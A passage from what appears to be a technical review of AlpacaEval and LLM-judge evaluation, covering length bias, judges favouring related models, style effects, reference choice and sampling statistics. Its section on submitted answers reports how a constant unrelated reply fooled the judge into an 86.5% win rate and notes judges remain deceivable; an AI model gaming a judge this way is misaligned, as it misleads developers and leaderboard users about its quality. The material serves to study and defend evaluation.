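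Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The damaged answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the uncorrected regression formula would have given them a length-adjusted win rate of 25.9%. To prevent this, they add a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes as much of the poor performance as it can to the model term before attributing any to the length term. The penalty lowered the score to 12.2%, which removes about 60% of the benefit of cheating but is still more than three times the raw win rate. They report that the penalty has no noticeable effect on honest entries.

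The guard may under-correct for models whose answers are always long. If the verdicts aren't enough to separate the model term from the length term, a penalty on φ shifts some of the effect of length into the model term, and part of the model's advantage from length survives the correction. Checking how much each model's answer lengths vary would help with both problems.

### Length preference in newer judges

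GPT-4 Turbo's taste for long answers is not shared by every newer judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, took 50 answers and had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand them to nearly three times their length without adding facts. The score in the table below is the share of pairs on which a judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead measured the correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench's ordinary answers, for 21 judges. Five judges appear in both studies:

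| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The correlations suggest that length no longer matters, while Soumik's scores suggest that it strongly affects three of the five judges. The controlled pairs are better evidence because the two answers were supposed to differ in only one way. A correlation on ordinary answers mixes length with quality. If better answers on MT-Bench also tend to be longer, an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation, and one that penalized length might show none. Norman and colleagues warn that their result rests on one set of judging instructions and one measure, and doesn't mean that the bias is solved.

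With only 50 pairs, each of Soumik's scores has a standard error of up to 0.14, so the small negative scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The two Gemini judges may also have favoured the expansions because a Gemini model wrote them, though this can't explain Llama's result. In a second test, Soumik cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even those that didn't reward padding favoured longer answers when the extra text was useful. None of the alternative prompts and voting schemes Soumik tried reduced the preference for length in every judge.

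The most recent judges may instead be biased against longer answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used 500 pairs of correct answers, one written to be clearer than the other, and padded one answer in each pair. They counted a judge as biased if padding clearly changed more than 5% of its verdicts, beyond those that changed when they repeated the question. All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were biased against the clearer answer when it was padded. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding.

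It isn't clear that punishing padding is a mistake, since padding wastes the reader's time and nobody collected human verdicts on the padded pairs. The judges were also told to ignore length, whereas AlpacaEval's judge is told to rank answers as most people would, so the results of Lukassen and colleagues may not carry over exactly to AlpacaEval.

Anyone who runs AlpacaEval with a new judge should refit the length correction, because the leaderboard's prompt difficulties come from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and may not suit a judge with different preferences. The regression itself can handle a judge that favors shorter answers. Its length coefficient, φ, can be negative, in which case the correction raises the score of a model whose answers are longer than the reference model's.

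### Other corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler methods. A length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for prompts where the tested model wrote the longer answer and one for prompts where it wrote the shorter. It becomes unstable if either group is small, and truncation raised it by 40.8 points. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised it by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but it varied more when they asked models for concise or detailed answers (by 15% of the average score, compared with 10% for the regression).

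Hu and colleagues match lengths before judging instead of adjusting the score afterwards. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, stores five reference answers to each prompt, the shortest under 200 words and the longest between 800 and 1,000. It compares the tested model's answer with the reference in the same length range. On GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers, the judge's win rate was within about one point of the human win rate on the same pairs. Matching lengths avoids guessing how a long-winded model would do at another length. However, a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo stretched to 900 words may be worse than one it would naturally write, and therefore easier to beat.

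*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no correct length. For example, a request for information about a tennis player could call for two sentences or several pages. The paper's version of AlpacaEval adds a word limit to 802 of the prompts (the other three already had one) and counts any answer over the limit as a loss. The limit is the length of the shortest of the answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that answer is also the reference.

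Setting a word limit removes the reward for long answers, but it also changes what the benchmark measures. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of the prompts and won 29% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it on 10% and won 39%. On the ordinary benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's length-corrected score was 55% and Llama's was 34%. The new ranking reflects how well models follow a word limit as well as how good their answers are, which is useful to developers whose applications have such limits.

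*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) still uses regression to correct for length. It uses version 2 of Arena-Hard, which estimates all the models' strengths together from their wins and losses and includes length in the same calculation. After this adjustment, one small model's score on hard prompts fell from 20.4 to 17.3. A joint fit can estimate a single effect of length from all the models, which helps when one model never writes short answers, but it assumes that length affects every model's chances of winning in the same way.

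*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies AlpacaEval's length-correction formula to translations. The corrected and raw win rates differed by only one or two points, probably because the source text largely determines the length of a translation. The paper sets a minimum of about 400 items per comparison for a stable correction and reports only raw win rates for smaller groups. A developer who scores 100 or 200 of AlpacaEval's prompts may therefore have too few for the length correction, even if the raw win rate is precise enough.

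Researchers with access to a judge's internals can try to remove its length bias there. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this with reward models on school mathematics problems. One 8-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 84.9% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 71.0% when it was verbose. The correction raised its accuracy to 81.4% when the correct answer was verbose and barely changed it when the correct answer was concise. An older, smaller model favored verbose answers, and picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. The correction lowered this to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the model had been relying on length rather than correctness.

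## Experiments that change the judge, the reference model or the style of answers

A model's win rate can change without its answers getting any better. It also depends on the answers' length, format and phrasing, on which model judges them, and on which reference model's answers they are compared with.

### Judges that favour related models

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the reference model that other models are compared with. If GPT-4 Turbo favours its own writing, the win rates of all unrelated models fall, though their order may not change. Models that write like GPT-4 would not be marked down in this way and would rank too high. Developers often train small models on a stronger model's answers, and AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI warns that a judge may favour models fine-tuned on its outputs.

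Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained one copy of each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The copies started from versions with no instruction training, so they had not already learned another model's habits that way. The three large models then judged the copies against one another on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts.

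Suppose the copy taught by GPT-4o wins 60% of its comparisons with the copy taught by Gemini when GPT-4o judges, but 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher, a difference equal to 20% of the average. The same calculation also gives 20% for the other copy, and the "leakage score" is the mean of the two percentages. The score equals the change in win rate between judges, in percentage points, when the copies are evenly matched, and is somewhat larger than that change when they are not.

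| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 18.6% | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama and Gemini | 19.8% | 18.4% | 13.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 1.4% | 2.3% | −1.5% | 1.0% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini. Perhaps Gemini favours its own students unusually strongly, or perhaps GPT-4o and Llama share a preference that Gemini lacks. We can't tell which from the score, because it compares the judges only with each other, not with people. For the same reason, we can't use it to detect any bias that GPT-4o and Llama have in common.

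The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral copies taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the AlpacaEval score fell from 18.4% to 7.6% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged instead, and to 2.2% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score was only 2.7% when the copies learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers rather than from answers the teachers wrote.

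Judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers. But a small text classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits from their teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the leakage seems to come from style.

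Dubois and colleagues, however, found that three judges ranked a subset of AlpacaEval's models in the same order. The two findings are compatible, because a nine-point bias toward models related to the judge will decide most comparisons between copies of the same small model but won't reverse the order of two models that are 30 points apart. Han and Kim's five newer judges did produce different rankings of nine strong systems, though not necessarily because of self-preference.

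Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much judges favour their own model family, using four families of open models from 2024 and prompts from AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges favoured their own family by 6.7 points on average, and Qwen's and Yi's judges each did so by 7.6. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly measured the quality of the answers. By that method, Qwen's judge favoured Qwen by 16 points and Yi's judge did not favour Yi at all, largely because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

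The median gap between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points. This gap and the family advantage are different quantities, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but a family advantage of several points could easily reorder close competitors.

More recent judges still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, and removing the list of grading criteria made almost no difference.

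How often a judge picks its own answer is a poor measure of its bias toward its own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked that model first overall. The two Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers highly, but both ranked them higher than the other judges did. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so these results show that the judges differ but don't show which ranking a doctor would endorse. A judge might be right to value something in its own answer that the others missed.

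Judges do not always favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge rated its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

Several remedies reduce a judge's bias towards related models, but none removes it. Li and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already judged, with one answer in each pair from a model related to GPT-4, and measured how far GPT-4's mistakes favoured that model. The bias was still about 18 points after they changed the prompt, but fell to 7.3 when they adjusted the scores with a separate calibration set. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) also corrects verdicts after the judge has given them. Its method reduces errors for known groups of answers, such as those from the judge's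 own model family, as well as for groups that nobody specified in advance.

A simpler option is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the tested models, or to average judges from several families. However, when one judge on Awuni and colleagues' panel shared a family with one of the competitors, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. A team that uses a model to produce or select training data should evaluate with a different one. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) takes this approach, but acknowledges that two separate judges may still have learned from overlapping data.

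### The choice of reference model

Ranking every model by its win rate against one reference assumes that preferences are transitive: a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This can fail even when every single verdict is reasonable. Suppose a judge ranks three answers on three criteria, then picks whichever of two answers is better on most of them:

| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity |
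|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Answer A beats answer B on accuracy and detail, B beats answer C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on detail and clarity, so their ranking depends on which one is the reference. If A is the reference, C ranks first because it beats A, and B ranks last because it loses to A. The ranking is A, B, C if B is the reference, and B, C, A if C is the reference.

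Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, where the judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found cycles on about 4% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, however far apart the models were.

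After the researchers averaged over all the prompts and both answer orders, no three of their 20 models beat one another in a cycle, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. With consistent preferences, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Chance might explain the gap.

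Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists, although two lists agreed on the rank of 61% of the models on average. Keeping the same rank in every list is a strict requirement, because one swap between two closely matched models in any list disqualifies both. Some swaps would happen even with a perfectly consistent judge, since 805 prompts cannot reliably separate models of nearly equal strength.

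Their remedy is to compare every pair of models and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This gives each model a strength β and predicts that model *i* beats model *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*)). The fitted strengths are the ones that best explain all the results together, so no single opponent determines the ranking. The published Kendall correlations with Chatbot Arena imply the following numbers of model pairs, out of 190, in a different order from the Arena's:

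| | One reference | Every pair compared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 35 | 30 |
| Corrected for length | 17 | 13 |

Comparing every pair of models helps a little, but the length correction helps much more and needs no extra comparisons. A full tournament of 20 models needs 190 sets of comparisons, about ten times as many as comparing each model with a single reference. Xu and colleagues also propose a schedule with fewer comparisons, which matches a new model with opponents near its apparent level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model would face five opponents instead of 19. The rankings from this schedule matched the Arena's almost as well as the full tournament's did.

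Changing the judge's prompt helps less. Giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles, but asking it to reason first or allowing it to declare ties increased the number. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes removing inconsistent examples from the data used to train a judge, which only helps people who train their own.

GPT-4 Turbo did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer judges probably produce fewer cycles still, but these experiments tested only those two. Even a consistent judge would need a suitable reference. Against text-davinci-003, the weak reference in version 1, GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%, which left little room for stronger models to score higher. Strong models from 2026 are likely to have similarly high, closely spaced win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers from 2023. A developer comparing two such models would learn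 more by having the judge compare them directly.

### Style against content

Judges' self-preference seems to depend partly on style, which also affects their verdicts on unrelated models. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied this on Arena-Hard, which normally uses the same judge as AlpacaEval 2. Judges gave an overall preference and separate preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with a model's overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

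That correlation doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. A judge might form an overall impression first and then give a style score to match. Editing the answers is a better test. The researchers took the answers of their best model, changed them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
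| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic but accurate answer did far worse than a polite one with a serious error. However, the sarcasm affected every sentence, while the error was a single fact that a small judge may have missed. The table still shows that a model can get important facts wrong and keep most of its score, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o mini would treat an error it had detected.

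Feuer and colleagues also compared judges' preferences with 19 existing tests that have known answers, covering knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different set of example answers, and measured what changed after further training on preferences:

| Initial training data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
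| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Preference training more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8, while its knowledge score fell. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from chance. The 23-point gain is therefore not a general improvement. The judge's verdicts may still predict what people like, since an answer can become more pleasant to read without becoming more knowledgeable.

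Human voters share some of this preference. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The human votes in Chatbot Arena had correlations of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. Arena-Hard's judge therefore agreed less with these tests than the voters did, though eight models are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

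Formatting alone still sways some newer judges. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale as in the length test, where 0 means no preference, the preference for formatting was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, 73% may not differ much from the human rate, but 97% clearly does.

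Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and found that this changed the verdicts of judges from 2026 at least as much as those of judges from 2024. They also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that only outputs a probability for each option. A typical one picked the better answer 99% of the time before that answer was rewritten in an emotional tone and 42% of the time afterwards. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because the better answer's main advantage was clarity, which the rewrite may have reduced.

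Recent judges also judged good answers less favourably when the researchers added an invented citation. This may be sound judgement rather than bias, since a made-up source is a reason to distrust an answer. Testing the judges with real citations would show which it is.

No single fix covers all of these problems. Converting both answers to plain text before judging would remove the effect of formatting but not of tone, and the judge would no longer see formatting that helps the reader. Soumik had judges score five criteria, reason step by step and compare each pair in both orders. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. The method also declares a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts, so some of the gain may come from matching human ties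 rather than from better judgments of content. For factual accuracy, a separate test with known answers is safer than any change to the judge's prompt.

### Submitted answers and manipulation

Someone who wants a high score can deliberately exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by giving the same reply to every prompt, though it was unrelated to any of them and no human reader would have preferred it to a real answer.

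At the time, the best verified entry on the leaderboard scored 57.5% and the best community entry scored 78.5%. AlpacaEval's maintainers generate the model's answers and run the evaluation themselves for verified entries, but rely on what the submitter sends for community entries, which is the software's default label. The highest scores on the leaderboard were therefore also the ones with the weakest checks. The 21-point difference does not show that anyone cheated, because community entries can include models tuned heavily to score well with the judge.

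On a leaderboard that accepts submitted answers, a high score is therefore not evidence that the answers are good, or even that they respond to the prompts. Generating the answers independently guards against edited or substituted ones, but not against a model that has learned to produce text that misleads the judge, so people also need to read a sample. A few minutes' reading would expose a fixed reply, but Zheng and colleagues warn that someone determined to cheat could produce answers that are much harder to spot.

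The judge they deceived is no longer available, but other judges can be deceived too. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and concluded that evaluation systems based on model judges still have significant vulnerabilities. The risk is smaller for a developer who privately compares versions of their own model, since nobody is trying to fool the judge. But training the model to maximise that judge's score can still exploit the weakness by accident.

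## The sampling error from scoring part of the test set

A developer who scores 200 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts gets a win rate that depends partly on which 200 they drew. A simple formula gives the size of this sampling error, so the developer can calculate it before paying for anything, whereas the judge's biases are hard to predict.

### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose the judge gives a plain win or loss on each prompt, and the tested model would win a share *p* of all such prompts. One verdict is then 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is:

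*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

If the prompts are independent, the variances add up, so the number of wins on *n* prompts has a variance of *n* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *n* to get the win rate divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

It is largest when the model wins half its comparisons:

| Prompts | Standard error at *p* = 50% | 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) |
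|---|---|---|
| 805 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 |

Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, the number of prompts, so scoring a quarter of them doubles the error. Halving the error of the full set would take four times as many prompts, about 3,200.

The formula reproduces, to within 0.1 point, the standard errors that AlpacaEval's version 1 leaderboard on PyPI lists for eight models besides the reference. These range from 0.7 points for GPT-4, which has a 95.3% win rate, to 1.7 points for a model with a 41.2% win rate.

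### Verdicts given as probabilities

In version 2, the judge's verdict on a prompt is a probability, which usually makes the error smaller. Verdicts of 1 and 0 average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.25. Verdicts of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same average but a variance of only 0.09. In general, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the judge's probability on prompt *i* and *p* is the average of these probabilities. The yes-or-no formula therefore overestimates the error for fractional scores, as Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model tests. It is safer to divide the standard deviation of the actual scores by √*n*, as AlpacaEval's software does.

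Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts reduces the standard error more when the judge is often unsure. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error on the full set would be 1.0 point instead of 1.8. Published results show a smaller reduction. *AlphaPO* (2025), a paper on a preference-training method, lists one model with a raw win rate of 45.61% and a standard error of 1.47 points, where the formula for yes-or-no verdicts gives 1.76. Getting that precision from yes-or-no verdicts would take about 1,150 prompts.

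Sometimes the sampling error is no smaller than it would be with yes-or-no verdicts. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports errors from the official software for 16 trained models, and 14 of those errors match the formula for yes-or-no verdicts almost exactly. Either the judge was nearly certain every time or the run used yes-or-no verdicts. The other two errors don't match, and one of them, 1.76 points at a win rate of 30.43%, is larger than 805 scores between 0 and 1 with that average could produce.

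The standard error of a win rate also falls when the win rate moves away from 50% or when the judge's verdicts are less confident, so a smaller standard error doesn't mean a steadier model. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) nevertheless treats a drop from 1.54 to 1.50 points as a sign of more stable performance.

### The full set or new prompts

Someone who scores 200 prompts may want to know what the model would have scored on all 805, perhaps to compare it with an older model that has a full run. In that case the only uncertainty is about the 605 prompts left out, and it disappears as the sample approaches the full set. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*), where *N* is the size of the full set:

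3.5 × √(1 − 200/805) = 3.1 points

The error falls only from 5.0 to 4.7 with 100 prompts and from 7.1 to 6.8 with 50, because samples this small leave most of the test set unscored.

More often, a developer wants to know how the model will do on new prompts of the same kind. Miller treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unlimited, unseen population. The correction doesn't apply in that case, so the error at 200 prompts stays at 3.5 points, and even the full set has an error of 1.8 points. Neither figure includes error from differences between AlpacaEval's prompts and those the developer's own users write. The 805 prompts are not a random sample of real requests, so "prompts of the same kind" means prompts like those in the five source collections.

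Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, predicted how much scores on a mathematics benchmark and a software benchmark would vary between subsamples, then measured the variation. Leaving out the finite-population correction made the predictions wrong by 13–35%. For 200 of AlpacaEval's prompts, leaving it out overstates the error in estimating the full-set score by 15%.

### Comparing two models

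Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 prompts, and the judge compares both with the reference model:

| | B beats the reference | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| **A beats the reference** | 37 | 18 |
| **A loses** | 8 | 37 |

A's win rate is 55% and B's is 45%, each with a standard error of 5.0 points. If the two results came from unrelated prompts, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be √(5.0² + 5.0²) ≈ 7 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

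But A and B had the same result on 74 of the prompts. The difference between them is +1 on 18 prompts, −1 on 8 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.26 − 0.10² = 0.25 and the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/100), or 5.0 points. The gap is now 2.0 standard errors, just past the 1.96 that the usual 95% test requires. Analyzing the difference on each prompt is called a paired comparison, and Miller calls its gain in precision "free".

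The size of the gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' results:

error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

When the two models have equal standard errors and ρ is 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their win rates equals that of a single model. The minimum detectable difference at 95% confidence is then 1.96 times that error. The figures in the table are based on plain verdicts, win rates near 50% and, for shared prompts, a correlation of 0.5.

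| Prompts per model | Gap needed, same prompts | Gap needed, separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 805 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 50 | 13.9 points | 19.6 points |

Giving each model its own random prompts wastes half of them, since 200 separate prompts per model detect the same gap as 100 shared ones. The last column assumes that the two sets don't overlap. Two independent draws of 200 from the 805 would share about 50 prompts, which lowers the smallest detectable gap from 9.8 points to about 9.2. Using one subsample for every model takes no extra work and detects much smaller gaps.

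*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, provides the best evidence for a correlation of 0.5. On most tests, the error of a paired difference was close to the error of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies. Those tests all had correct answers, which AlpacaEval lacks, so its correlation may differ. It is likely to be positive, because both models tend to win where the reference answer is poor. A developer can calculate the actual correlation from the results. With 200 prompts, the detectable gap falls to 4.4 points if the correlation is 0.8, as it might be between two versions of the same model, and rises to 8.8 points if it is 0.2.

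Part of the remaining error arises because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that pairing cut the detectable gap from 11 points to 8, and that pairing with averaged answers cut it to between 2 and 4. On a subsample, though, the money is better spent on new prompts. Answering a new prompt costs as much as answering an old one again, and it also reduces the error from the choice of prompts. Extra answers make sense once all 805 prompts are in use.

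### Significance and power

A significance test will often miss a true gap that is only just large enough to be significant. If A is truly 6.9 points better than B and both answer the same 200 prompts, the measured gap will be below 6.9 about half the time, and the developer will then find no significant difference. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap (80% power), the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which is 4.9 points at 805 prompts, 9.9 at 200, 14.0 at 100 and 19.8 at 50.

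Turned round, the same relation gives the number of prompts needed to find a particular gap:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / gap²

With plain verdicts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.25, so detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,200 prompts, nearly three times as many as AlpacaEval has. Distinguishing Guanaco-65B from Vicuna-13B, which were 1.4 points apart on the version 1 leaderboard, would take more than 8,000.

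Miller gets a much lower number for a 3-point gap, 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. Most of the difference comes from the example, which uses fractional scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Miller also makes an arithmetic error, using a variance of 1/9 when pairing at a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance from 1/6 to 1/12. With the correct variance, the example needs about 727 questions.

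Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. Suppose A is truly 3 points better and the developer uses 200 prompts. The measured gap will be significant only about 14% of the time, and when it is, it will be at least 6.9 points, more than double the true gap. A team that tries many small changes on 200 prompts and keeps the "significant" ones will usually find smaller gains when it measures them again.

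### Intervals for small samples

The 1.96 in these calculations comes from the normal distribution, which describes averages well when there are many prompts. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on small sets by simulating thousands of evaluations with known success rates and counting how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

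The true rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and the approximation is worst near the ends of that range. If a model loses every comparison, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its win rate were known exactly. This affects AlpacaEval 2, where weak models have very low win rates (Alpaca 7B won 2.6%).

Suppose a model wins 2 of 50 comparisons. The normal interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no results, instead includes every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely:

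(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 2 wins in 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. For 50 wins in 100, its endpoints differ from those of the normal approximation by only 0.2 points, so the choice of method matters little for win rates near 50%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that initially assumes all win rates are equally likely, and it performed about as well as the Wilson interval.

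In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested methods for paired comparisons on samples of 15 to 100 items and recommends the Bonett–Price interval for yes-or-no results. This method adds two imaginary prompts to the data, one that only A wins and one that only B wins, and then applies the normal formula. In the example with 100 prompts, the ordinary interval for A's lead is 0.2 to 19.8 points, while the Bonett–Price interval is −0.2 to 19.8, so the lead is no longer significant. The two intervals are practically the same, so a developer shouldn't base a decision on whether the lower end is just above or just below zero.

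Arawjo found that Bonett–Price did better in the worst cases than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired results. Both papers advise against the bootstrap on small samples, because its intervals were usually too narrow. The Wilson and Bonett–Price formulas are for plain wins and losses. For fractional scores like those of version 2, Arawjo recommends a *t*-interval on a logit scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 100%.

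### Choosing the prompts

A simple random draw of 200 prompts may over-represent some of AlpacaEval's five sources. The Vicuna set has 80 of the 805 prompts, so the draw should include about 20 of them, but could easily include 13 or 27. Stratified sampling fixes each source's share in advance and draws at random within each source. A proportional sample of 200 has 62 prompts from Self-instruct, 47 from Open Assistant, 39 from Koala, 32 from Anthropic's helpfulness set and 20 from Vicuna.

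Stratifying the sample by source removes the error that comes from differences between sources, which is probably small. If a model's win rate typically varies by 10 points from source to source, those differences account for about 4% of the variance, and stratifying lowers the standard error at 200 prompts only from 3.54 to 3.46 points. It is still worth doing because it takes no extra effort and prevents the sample from over-representing some sources by chance.

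Taking all the prompts from one or two sources is riskier than drawing them at random. In Qiu's mathematics benchmark, many problems were variants of the same template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. AlpacaEval's sources are broad collections rather than near-copies of one question, so the increase should be closer to the one Qiu found for software tasks. There, drawing 40 tasks from two code repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Giving every repository the same chance of selection, regardless of size, also shifted the average score by 3 to 4 points. A developer who takes 40 prompts from each of AlpacaEval's sources should therefore weight each source's results by its size.

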